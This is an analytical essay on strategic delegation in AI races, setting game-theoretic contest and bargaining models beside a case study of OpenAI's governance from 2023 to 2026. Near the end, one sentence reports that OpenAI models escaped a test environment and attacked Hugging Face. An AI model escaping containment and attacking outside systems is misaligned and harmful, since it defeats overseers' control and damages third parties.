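Even in a lab with no quarrelling committee, the manager may have different aims from the owners, who sometimes gain by appointing such a manager. *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) opens by quoting the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that "it may also be rational for a rational player to select irrational agents".

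Suppose the owner of a lab warns two rivals that he will outspend them whatever it costs. They know that he cares about profit and that carrying out the threat would lose him money, so they ignore him. If he hands the lab to a manager who loves winning and cares little about the cost, they have reason to believe the threat and may decide to spend less. Economists use the term strategic delegation for giving a decision to someone whose goals differ from one's own in order to change how rivals behave. A race model that gives each lab one fixed set of preferences leaves this out, because the owner can change the lab's preferences by choosing a manager, and can do so to influence rivals.

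### Owners set the pay, then managers compete

In the 1980s John Vickers, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, and Steven Sklivas turned Schelling's idea into a two-stage game. Owners first decide how to pay their managers, and everyone sees the contracts. The managers then compete, each trying to maximise his own pay. When choosing a contract, an owner therefore has to work out how both managers will respond.

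Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, use an example with two firms. The price is 60 minus total output, and production costs nothing. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 20 units, the price is 20 and each owner earns 400. Now one owner adds a bonus of 12 for every unit sold. His manager makes 28 units, the other manager cuts back to 16, and the price falls to 16. The owner who pays the bonus earns 448 and the other earns 256. The second owner can recover some of the loss by paying the same bonus, but then both firms make 24 units at a price of 12 and each owner earns only 288, so the owners face a prisoner's dilemma.

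The bonus works because the rival cuts back. Economists call choices strategic substitutes when more from one side leads to less from the other. Prices are usually strategic complements, so a firm that expects its rival to charge more will charge more too. An owner whose firm competes on price therefore wants a manager who will set a high price, because that encourages the rival to raise its own.

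Potters and Yang show the reversal in a model where each manager maximises a weighted sum of the two owners' payoffs. With substitutes, each manager in equilibrium puts a weight of 1.4 on his own owner's payoff and −0.4 on the rival owner's, so he will give up some profit to hurt the rival. Each owner gets 67.2, compared with 73.5 if both managers shared their owners' goals. With complements, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and each owner gets 67.2, compared with 44.4 if the managers shared their owners' goals.

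Whether an AI lab's owner should want an aggressive or a cautious chief executive therefore depends on how rivals react. A cautious one could slow everyone down if rivals speed up when they see the lab speed up, but an aggressive one serves the owner better if the lab's speed discourages them.

### A contest between three labs

In a contest, players spend resources they can't recover to raise their chance or share of a prize. Research races are often modelled this way. *Strategic Delegation and Mergers in Oligopolistic Contests* (Kräkel and Sliwka, 2002) combines a contest with the two-stage game.

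Suppose the labs compete for a prize worth 1. A lab that spends x wins a share equal to x divided by the total spending of all labs, and its profit is that share minus x. The owner wants profit but pays the manager based on a weighted average of profit, with weight a, and sales, with weight 1 − a. Sales are the lab's share of the prize, so the manager maximises the share minus a times x. A manager with a = 1 has the owner's goals, while one with a = 1/2 counts every dollar spent as 50 cents.

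The manager keeps spending until the share he gains from one more dollar equals a. If R is the rivals' spending and T is everyone's, this happens when R/T² = a. With three identical labs that each spend x, R is 2x and T is 3x, so x = 2/(9a). When the managers care only about profit, a is 1, so each lab spends 0.222 and each owner's profit is 1/3 − 0.222 = 0.111.

Now one owner lowers his manager's weight on profit to 2/3 while the others keep theirs at 1. His lab raises its spending to 0.375, and each rival cuts back to 0.188. He wins half the prize and his profit rises to 0.125, while each rival's falls to 0.063.

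The rivals' owners can do the same. If the other two managers have weight b, an owner's best choice is a = 2b(3 − 2b)/(2b + 1). In a symmetric equilibrium, a = b = 5/6. Each lab then spends 0.267, and each owner's profit falls to 0.067. All three owners would be better off if none delegated, yet Kräkel and Sliwka find that each gains by delegating, whatever the others do, provided that a manager isn't too expensive to hire.

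With two labs, delegation changes nothing. A manager's best spending rises with the rivals' total spending up to a point, then falls. For a manager who cares only about profit, that point is 0.25, which is also what each lab spends in a two-lab race. If one lab spends slightly more, the other therefore barely reacts, and the first lab's owner gains nothing from the increase. In a three-lab race, each manager's rivals together spend 0.444, well past the turning point, so when one lab spends more, the others spend less.

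The same formulas give results for larger races:

| Labs | Weight on profit | Total spending without delegation | Total spending with delegation | Each owner's profit without delegation | Each owner's profit with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.111 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.063 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.800 | 0.941 | 0.040 | 0.012 |
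| 10 | 0.91 | 0.900 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

Owners distort their managers' goals most when three or four labs compete. When there are many labs, no single lab can discourage the others much, and competition has already used up most of the prize's value.

Kräkel and Sliwka's model does not include disasters, so this illustration adds them. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 0.3 times total spending. In the three-lab race, the chance is 20 per cent if the owners run the labs themselves and 24 per cent if they hire managers. Hiring managers raises the chance by one fifth whatever multiplier is used, although nobody has become more hostile or less informed. The illustration assumes that the money buys speed and that the owners ignore the risk of disaster when they write the contracts. If the money went to safety tests instead, more spending would lower the risk.

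Delegation also makes mergers more attractive, which matters because Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging as a way to reduce risk. In this model, a merger means one owner buys another lab and shuts it down. Suppose two of four labs merge. Without delegation, their owners' combined earnings fall from 0.125 to 0.111, so they have no reason to merge. With delegation, their combined earnings rise from 0.05 to 0.067. The harder the managers compete, the more their owners will pay to remove a competitor. But every surviving lab benefits from a merger, so an owner may wait for others to do the buying. When all owners can bid at the same time, Kräkel and Sliwka find no mergers in equilibrium with ten or more labs.

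### One manager who drives the others out

The three-lab game also has unequal equilibria. One owner sets the weight on profit at zero, so that his manager cares only about sales and spends as if money were free. The other managers stay out of the race. By the proof in Kräkel and Sliwka's appendix, their weight on profit is 3/2, which means they count every dollar as $1.50. The all-out manager spends 0.667, they spend nothing, and his owner keeps 0.333, three times what he would earn without delegation. (The proposition in the main text has slightly different values, which don't satisfy the condition in the proof.)

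The other owners can't fix this by hiring all-out managers of their own, because two managers who treat money as free would outbid each other without limit and ruin both their owners.

This equilibrium seems unlikely to arise in practice. The rivals' managers must be unusually reluctant to spend, because if they counted a dollar of spending as less than $1.50, the first owner would do better with a less extreme manager. The all-out manager must also stop at 0.667, though he has no reason to save money. Kräkel and Sliwka consider the symmetric equilibrium more plausible. Still, total spending is 0.667 here, compared with 0.8 when all three owners hire moderately aggressive managers. If risk rises with total spending, one all-out manager with no active rivals would be no more dangerous than three owners who run their own labs.

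Even two labs may end up unequal under different rules. In the contest above, a lab that spends slightly more than its rival wins a slightly larger share. *Strategic delegation in oligopolistic tournaments* (Kräkel, 2005) instead models a tournament, where the best performer wins and luck plays some part. Although the firms start out identical, one owner rewards sales and the other penalises them. As luck disappears, the more aggressive owner pays his manager for sales alone. The team with the highest score also wins in Armstrong and colleagues' race, so the finding that delegation doesn't matter between two labs is probably not reassuring.

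### Managers who calm the race

Some models give the opposite result. *In Defense of Lawyers* (Wärneryd, 2000) studies two sides in a dispute such as a lawsuit. Both prefer a rule that forces them to hire agents, even though neither can observe how hard its agent works.

The contest rule for the labs shows how this can happen. When two sides compete in person, each spends 0.25 and expects to keep 0.25. Suppose each side instead promises an agent a cut of the prize if he wins, and the agent covers his own spending. The best cut to offer is one third. Each agent then spends only 0.083, because he can win only a third of the prize. The two sides still have equal chances, and each expects to keep 0.333. Baik and Kim (1997) also found, in a model that takes the agents' pay terms as given, that two sides spend less when both hire agents than when they compete in person.

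The sign depends on who is assumed to pay for the manager's effort. An agent who gets one third of the prize and bears the full cost behaves like a manager who counts each dollar of cost as three. Kräkel and Sliwka's manager counts it as 83 cents, because he is spending the firm's money and his contract doesn't hold him accountable for all of it. Owners in their model can also strengthen his incentive to win without paying him more overall, by lowering his fixed salary until he earns no more than he could elsewhere. An owner who instead pays the manager a share of the prize has to give up more of the winnings to get more effort, and so buys little of it.

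A chief executive who buys chips with investors' money is more like Kräkel and Sliwka's manager. Personal liability for accidents would make him less like that manager, because he would then bear some of the cost of going fast.

*Commitment in R&D Tournaments via Strategic Delegation to Overoptimistic Managers* (Englmaier, 2010) models owners who influence how hard their firm competes by hiring a manager with particular beliefs. Two firms invest in lowering their production costs, and the one with lower costs takes the whole market. Each manager gets a private benefit from winning, such as better career prospects. An overoptimistic manager thinks his firm has a head start and that his rival agrees. He puts in less effort as a result, because extra effort is most valuable in a close race.

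Suppose winning is worth 4 to a manager, luck can move each firm's costs by up to 2 in either direction, and an effort of x costs half of x². Englmaier's formulas then give an effort of 1 for a realistic manager, at a cost of 0.5. A manager who imagines a head start of 2 chooses an effort of 0.5, at a cost of 0.125. Because both owners hire managers like this, each firm still has an even chance of winning. The most overoptimistic managers should turn up where research is moderately risky. If luck matters a lot, managers don't try very hard anyway, and if it hardly matters, a relaxed manager is too easy to beat.

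An optimistic chief executive who believes the lab has a long lead may allow more time for testing, but one who believes the AI system is harmless may see no need for tests. Englmaier's result gives no reason to expect the second executive to slow down.

Owners can influence behaviour through the structure of the firm as well as pay. In *Organizational Design and the Intensity of Rivalry*, Vroom (2006) finds that when firms' choices are strategic substitutes, using either pay or structure alone makes firms too aggressive, but using both together may reverse this. A modeller who adds managers to a race therefore can't assume the managers will speed it up.

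### Contracts that rivals can see

An aggressive manager can discourage rivals only if they know about his incentives and expect them to last. In the three-lab example, the owner who delegated alone earned 0.125 because his rivals cut back to 0.188 each. Once they have cut back, he could earn 0.150 if his lab spent 0.237 instead of 0.375, so he is tempted to tell his manager privately to ease off. Rivals who expect him to do this won't cut back. Wärneryd's result that delegation calms a race survives secret renegotiation, so secrecy is a bigger problem for models in which delegation speeds up a race.

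Huck and colleagues tested the two-firm game with 72 students in Berlin. Some played owners and others managers, and each owner kept the same manager for 15 rounds. Owners chose between a contract based on profit alone and one with the sales bonus of 12. Both managers saw the contracts and then chose their output. The theory predicts that every owner will choose the bonus contract, but in three versions of the experiment, owners chose it only 18, 16 and 27 per cent of the time.

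The owners had good reason not to offer the bonus. When only one firm had it, the rival should in theory have cut output to 16 units, but across the three versions such rivals averaged between 20.6 and 23. In one version, an owner who paid the bonus alone earned 293 points on average, against about 450 in theory. Huck and colleagues think the managers without the bonus were willing to lose money to avoid falling behind a rival. If the staff of real labs feel the same way, an aggressive appointment would provoke rivals instead of discouraging them, and total spending would rise by more than the theory predicts.

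Potters and Yang ran a larger experiment with 180 participants and let owners choose any weight from 0 to 2 on their own payoff. With strategic substitutes, the average weight was 1.38, close to the predicted 1.4. With complements, the average was 1.19 rather than the predicted 0.6, so owners encouraged aggression when the theory predicted they would encourage cooperation. The managers in that version were already more cooperative than their incentives implied, which gave owners less reason to encourage cooperation. Disadvantaged managers punished aggressive rivals here too, but not enough to make aggression a clear mistake.

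*Strategic Delegation in Experimental Duopolies with Endogenous Incentive Contracts* (2008) fits the theory less well. Owners could reward managers for revenue or for doing better than the other firm, and most chose the second, roughly as predicted. But output didn't respond to the type of contract or to its terms. This is a serious failure for the theory, because delegation is supposed to work through the managers' choices.

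Evidence from real companies is more favourable. From 2006, a US rule made listed companies publish details of how they pay top executives. Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, found that in industries where firms' choices appear to be strategic substitutes, about 10 per cent of firms began to tie the chief executive's pay to revenue in the first year under the rule. The figure was over 15 per cent for firms with above-median market shares and under 7 per cent for the rest, as one would expect if firms were trying to influence rivals. Industries with strategic complements showed no such pattern.

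Bloomfield also found that firms in the first group spent less on production when their rivals relied more on revenue-based pay, but only after the rule took effect. A later version of the study, Bloomfield (2021), *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment*, links the change in pay to higher production spending and lower profit margins. The main weakness is that it's hard to tell which industries have substitutes and which have complements, though Bloomfield used three measures.

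### Countries that choose leaders biased toward war

Countries can delegate too. Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, define a leader's bias as the leader's share of the gains from a war divided by the leader's share of the losses. A leader with a bias of 1 is unbiased and weighs a war as the country would. A leader who would get most of the gains and few of the losses has a higher bias. Concern about staying in office can raise or lower this bias.

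In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. Fighting costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. An average citizen expects to lose 10 in a war, but a leader with a bias above 1.5 would start one. The countries can also make a binding deal in which one pays the other to keep the peace.

If both leaders are unbiased, there is no war and no payment. If one has a bias of 3 and the other is unbiased, the hawkish leader demands 10 to stay at peace, which is the most the other will pay. The hawk's country gains 10 without a war, so each country wants a hawk if the other has a dove. If both leaders have a bias of 3, there is no deal that both prefer to war. Against a hawk, a country loses 10 on average whether it pays or fights, so the model also has equilibria with war, though Jackson and Morelli consider them less reasonable.

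If countries could not make payments to each other, citizens would always want an unbiased leader, because a hawk would bring them only unwanted wars. A hawk is useful to them only when a deal is possible. In talks between the United States and China over AI, access to chips or a promise to slow down might take the place of money. If Jackson and Morelli's reasoning carries over, the prospect of an agreement gives each country a reason to choose a leader who is keener on racing than its citizens are.

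A country may also have to choose its leader before it knows what is at stake. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the winner of a war would take 40 and a 10 per cent chance that it would take 60. A leader with a bias of 2 gets a payment of 5 if the stakes are low and 10 if they are high. A leader with a bias of 3 gets 10 if the stakes are low but goes to war if they are high. The more hawkish leader brings in 8 on average and the other brings in 5.5, so the country picks the more hawkish one and accepts a 10 per cent chance of war. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time and finds that a country able to choose its leader always picks one biased toward war.

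These results depend on citizens choosing a leader based on how that leader will affect foreign rivals. Voters have many other concerns, and neither model provides evidence that they vote this way.

### How AI labs choose and pay their leaders

None of these tests involved an AI company, so the case that AI owners deliberately pick or pay leaders for aggression, or for caution, rests on an analogy with student experiments and firms in other industries. An aggressive chief executive is weak evidence for it, because the owners may have hired that person for talent, or a founder may have taken the job before there were outside owners. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in 2023 but he returned within days, which also suggests that a board can't always choose who leads a lab.

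Better evidence would be a contract that rewarded a chief executive for revenue, users or early releases at the expense of profit. Rivals would have to know about it before they set their own budgets, because a secret contract can't discourage them. A contract that withheld pay after a safety failure would suggest that the lab was encouraging caution. Outsiders are more likely to find such terms at a lab that has sold shares to the public, because the US disclosure rule applies to listed companies. Privately held labs can keep their contracts secret.

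## OpenAI: board, investors and chief executive, 2023 to 2026

Investors in OpenAI had less say over who ran it than most company owners do, because they could not elect the directors who chose its chief executive. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for larger research projects, and has controlled it since.

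In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire the chief executive, but they can still disagree. A chief executive knows more about the business than the directors do and may care more about growth or fame than profit, while a large investor may want quick returns that the directors think unwise. Shareholders can settle many of these disputes by voting the directors out. At OpenAI, nobody could vote out the nonprofit's directors, who chose their own successors and had a duty to its mission. They could therefore hold back a profitable product they thought was unsafe.

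Investors also accepted a cap on their returns, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit's mission, as AI Productivity explains. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money, so it would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable.

A modeller who knew only these rules might have assumed that OpenAI had the same preferences as its board. Tasha McCauley, who became a director in 2018, later testified that she had thought the structure could resist pressure from investors, but that it depended on the executives keeping the board informed, Piedmont Exedra reported.

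### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They also removed him and Brockman, the chairman, from the board, and Brockman then quit as president, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

The directors had the legal right to do this. They could also appoint a new chief executive, add directors of their choice and refuse to reverse their decision. But OpenAI needed computing power, new investment and hundreds of skilled employees, and the board could not force anyone to provide them.

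Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had no warning of Altman's dismissal. California Insider reported that by the next day he had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for people who left OpenAI. He offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them, and Microsoft soon announced that it had hired the two men.

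Carrying out this threat would have been expensive for Microsoft. It had invested $13 billion in OpenAI over five years and diverted scarce computers from its own AI teams. Nadella called this "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" in testimony reported by GeekWire. But hiring the staff would have saved part of that investment, and Nadella also wanted to keep them from starting a rival or joining Google or Musk. Microsoft could therefore tolerate a collapse at OpenAI better than the board.

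Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Many of them owned shares in the company, and a planned sale of employee shares to outside investors was at risk. Suppose one employee's shares are worth $2 million if OpenAI stays intact and nothing if most of her colleagues leave. If she expects them to stay, she would lose $2 million by leaving, but if she expects them to leave, she is better off taking a job at Microsoft because her shares will be worthless whatever she does. The letter made each employee more confident that the others would leave, and Microsoft's offer made leaving less risky.

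Signing could also protect the shares, because if the board gave in, the employee would keep her job and her $2 million. Carrying out the threat, however, would have destroyed the shares' value. Employees may also have signed out of loyalty to Altman or fear for their work, and we can't tell from their signatures which motive mattered most.

Some people who did not admire Altman still wanted him back. According to the news site SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that his return seemed the best way to stop the company from falling apart.

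The threat of mass resignation works only on directors who would rather have Altman back than have an OpenAI without its staff. Suppose a director gives a value of 10 to an OpenAI with a new chief executive and its staff intact, 4 to an OpenAI with Altman back, and 0 to an OpenAI that has lost its staff. The director should refuse to reinstate him only if the chance that the staff will stay is above 40 per cent. A director who thinks that Altman's OpenAI is worse than no OpenAI, and so values the company without its staff at 5, should refuse whatever the staff do.

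Sutskever had helped to organise Altman's dismissal, but he then signed the letter supporting Altman's return. He testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported.

By 21 November, Altman was discussing possible new directors by text with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. GeekWire published the names after a court released the messages. Nadella objected to two candidates because of their links to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in 2024. Altman proposed a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Microsoft's president thought Summers was too risky, but Altman said he would accept Summers to save the company.

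That was roughly the settlement. Of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, D'Angelo kept his seat and the other three left. Altman had to wait until March 2024 to rejoin the board. The old directors therefore used their legal rights to win some concessions, but they could not make the dismissal stand.

Musk's lawyers later argued that the messages showed how much influence Microsoft had over a board on which it had no formal role. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft had no vote but the board had good reason to choose directors that Microsoft could work with. Altman's supporters could make it too damaging for the board to use its right to choose the chief executive, whereas the models of delegation assume that whoever has such a right can use it.

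### Why the board dismissed Altman

The board's public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nadella testified that he never got a more specific reason, and called the directors' handling of the matter "amateur city".

Testimony in 2026 added some detail. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, cited concerns about Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight and his manipulation of board processes, along with complaints from two of his senior managers. She said she learned of ChatGPT's release only when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. Sutskever had compiled a 52-page document about Altman's conduct and considered that conduct unhelpful to any grand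 goal, including safe AGI, Republic World reported. Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman, said he told different people opposite things, according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

The law firm WilmerHale reached a milder conclusion after conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing more than 30,000 documents for OpenAI's new board. It found that the old directors acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". In its summary of the review, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale also criticised the old directors for acting hastily, without warning important partners or letting Altman respond to the board's concerns.

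Each account comes from people with something at stake. Musk's lawyers presented much of the testimony, and the directors who received WilmerHale's findings had joined the board because Altman came back. But both sides agree that trust had broken down, which matters for safety even if no dangerous product caused the quarrel. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. If they were right, the directors could have wanted a high safety level and got a low one without knowing it. Armstrong and colleagues' model rules this out by assuming that the safety level a team chooses is the one it carries out.

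### The 2025 restructuring

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* says the dismissal and its reversal led OpenAI to start changing its structure. The Japanese investment company SoftBank reportedly pressed for the change by making its approval of a $22.5 billion investment conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

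On 28 October 2025, after almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The law requires such a company to pursue a stated mission and to consider interests besides those of its shareholders. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received a 26 per cent stake in the new company, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. All of them now own ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

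The foundation's control of OpenAI Group comes from a special class of shares, Class N, rather than from these percentages. The shares let it appoint every director and replace directors at any time. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) calls the foundation's power to appoint directors "sole" but doesn't use that word about its power to remove them.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest formal power over safety. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI also agreed to a contract that in effect gives the committee a right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. On these issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that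 had campaigned over the restructuring, welcomed this rule as a critical requirement.

California also required yearly public reports on the mission, regular meetings with its attorney general, and at least 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control. Delaware's attorney general obtained a promise that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the company's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

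These terms have gaps. After the restructuring, everyone on the foundation's board, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. On most matters, the directors were therefore supervising themselves. The foundation's board can also give up its Class N shares, and the California agreement requires advance notice of a change of control but not the attorney general's consent. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

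The 2023 dismissal is some evidence that the nonprofit had tried to. Weissman's objection is stronger if it refers to what happened next, since the nonprofit used its most important power and had to reverse the decision within five days. The new terms give the foundation clearer legal rights, but they don't stop employees from leaving or investors from withholding money.

The foundation's own interests have changed too. If delaying a product cuts OpenAI Group's value by 10 per cent, the foundation loses $13 billion on paper, at the 2025 valuation. It could have spent that money on its charitable work, so even a director loyal to the mission may hesitate to delay. Under the mission-only rule, directors must ignore such losses in safety decisions, but a court would struggle to tell whether they had.

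### Elon Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. He sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a charity he had helped fund into a business. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to remove Altman, undo the conversion and award well over $100 billion in damages.

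The trial took place in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury had to decide whether the alleged harm took place before a specific date for each of the three claims: 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021, according to The American Bazaar.

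The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jury also did not need to consider Microsoft's role, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a competing business. Musk said he would appeal. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and plenty of evidence supported the jury's answer.

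In his suit, Musk, who owned a competing lab, asked a court to remove OpenAI's chief executive and change who controlled OpenAI. Most race models leave out this kind of move. They let a player respond to a rival's preferences but not go to court to change them. Musk may have cared about the charity, about slowing down a competitor, or both, and a win would have served either purpose.

The verdict removed an obstacle to selling shares to the public. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing. It had not settled on a date and said that some of its plans would probably be easier as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The filing didn't change who controlled OpenAI. A listing would bring in many more shareholders, but they could not elect directors while the foundation keeps its special rights.

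Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026. He had helped to develop a standard method for training language models from human feedback and later founded a group that studies whether AI systems are dangerous. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but stressed that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's practices in particular.

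### Does a safety mission need investors' money?

Critics of the restructuring can draw on the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, who argued in 1980 that nonprofits are useful where customers or donors can't easily check what they are getting. A business might secretly lower its quality and keep the savings, but a nonprofit has less reason to cheat because it has no owners to pay. Safety at an AI lab is hard for outsiders to check, which is a reason to make the lab a nonprofit. But the protection weakens when the people who run the lab own shares in it. Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake was worth $30 billion.

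David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk, said that a nonprofit's directors must oversee its executives and may dismiss a chief executive who doesn't advance the mission. Assuming Musk's lawyers could prove their facts, he thought OpenAI's board should not have tolerated a missing safety review or incomplete information. He also thought the nonprofit had given up a great deal to investors in 2023 and 2025 without properly valuing what it got in return.

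OpenAI's reply is that a lab without capital can't influence the most advanced AI at all. Taylor, the chairman since Altman's return, wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the new structure would let OpenAI raise the money its mission required. At the trial, the judge asked Sutskever whether the technology could have become powerful without substantial capital. He said that without funding "there is no big computer" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*). OpenAI's lawyers added that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026).

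Campbell accepted that commercial products needed a lot of computing power but said that the mission did not necessarily need it. The disagreement is partly about what the mission involves. If OpenAI has to build AGI itself to make it safe, Sutskever's answer is hard to rebut, but OpenAI would need much less money if it could fulfil its mission by studying risks and advising others.

Even if OpenAI has to build AGI, more capital helps only if OpenAI doesn't give up too much caution to get it. Suppose a small, careful lab has a 10 per cent chance of building the first powerful AI, which would then be safe with probability 0.9. If its rivals' AI would be safe with probability 0.5, the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 54 per cent. Now suppose investors' money raises the lab's chance of winning to 50 per cent. The money improves the overall chance as long as the probability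 that the lab's AI would be safe stays above 0.58, about a third lower than before. But the lab's new spending may also frighten its rivals into taking more risks. If the probability that their AI would be safe falls to 0.4, the lab's has to stay above 0.68.

The argument for raising capital is therefore reasonable, but it depends on a promise that the lab will stay more careful than its rivals after it raises the money. It also doesn't show that investors needed every concession they received. Microsoft's lawyer asked Schizer what OpenAI's nonprofit, whose stake was then worth about $200 billion, couldn't do for lack of money. Schizer replied only that the nonprofit could have had more.

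### What a race model would have predicted

Armstrong and colleagues' model can be adapted to estimate what difference the change of control should have made. Suppose there are two labs, OpenAI and one rival, that don't know their own or each other's capability, and that µ = 1. Suppose also that the old board had enmity 1/2, because it cared about humanity more than about winning, and that the restored chief executive and the rival both have enmity 1. These values are illustrative guesses.

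Let s be OpenAI's safety level, r the rival's, and d the difference between them. If OpenAI is the more careful lab, it wins with probability (1 − d)²/2. Under the old board, the gain from a small increase in safety equals the loss when (1 − d)²/2 = (1 − d)(s − r/2). The rival's condition is 1 − (1 − d)²/2 = (1 − d)r. Solving both equations gives the results below for the old board, and the formula for identical labs gives the results for the restored chief executive.

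| Who sets OpenAI's safety level | OpenAI's level | Rival's level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old board | 0.78 | 0.68 | 28% |
| Restored chief executive | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| New structure, if the safety committee insists on 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 28% |
| New structure, if the committee never intervenes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |

In the model, a careful board would make the rival more careful too, because the rival has less need to cut corners against a lab that is holding back. The model also predicts that OpenAI speeds up when Altman returns. Under the new structure, OpenAI could either speed up or hold back, depending on whether the committee is willing to use its veto and can withstand the reaction.

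Some of the evidence fits a fall in safety after 2023. Campbell saw OpenAI focus less on research and more on products. In 2024 it dissolved her team, which studied how to prepare for AGI, and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that it still had research leaders for each major risk, all reporting to its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A list of teams is a poor measure of safety, since a company can do more testing with fewer departments.

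The comparison with the old board is even less reliable. ChatGPT came out under that board, in November 2022, and Toner said she had not known about it in advance. The executives were already making important decisions about speed, so the board's preferences may never have determined OpenAI's safety level. In that case, the board-controlled lab in the first row of the table existed only formally, and Altman's return changed less in reality than it does in the model.

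Competition also grew over the same period, which could have lowered safety even if control of OpenAI had not changed. In the model, if every lab has enmity 1/2, going from two labs to four lowers the safety level from 1 to 1/2. An outsider who saw OpenAI become less careful would not know whether the change in directors or the added competition had caused it.

Evidence about the committee is also hard to interpret. It had the final say on the release of OpenAI's Astra model in September 2026, according to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). If a committee approves a model, it may be weak, or staff may have run extra tests because they expected it to object. The power to halt releases also could not have prevented the July 2026 incident, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee oversees development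 as well as release, but Kolter had made no public comment on that year's incidents by the time Christiano joined.

Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also promised a slower pace. An executive might say this because a strong board is pressing him, because he fears the technology, or because he hopes rivals will slow down too. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers the following month is just as hard to interpret, because the company and the researchers disagree about the reason.

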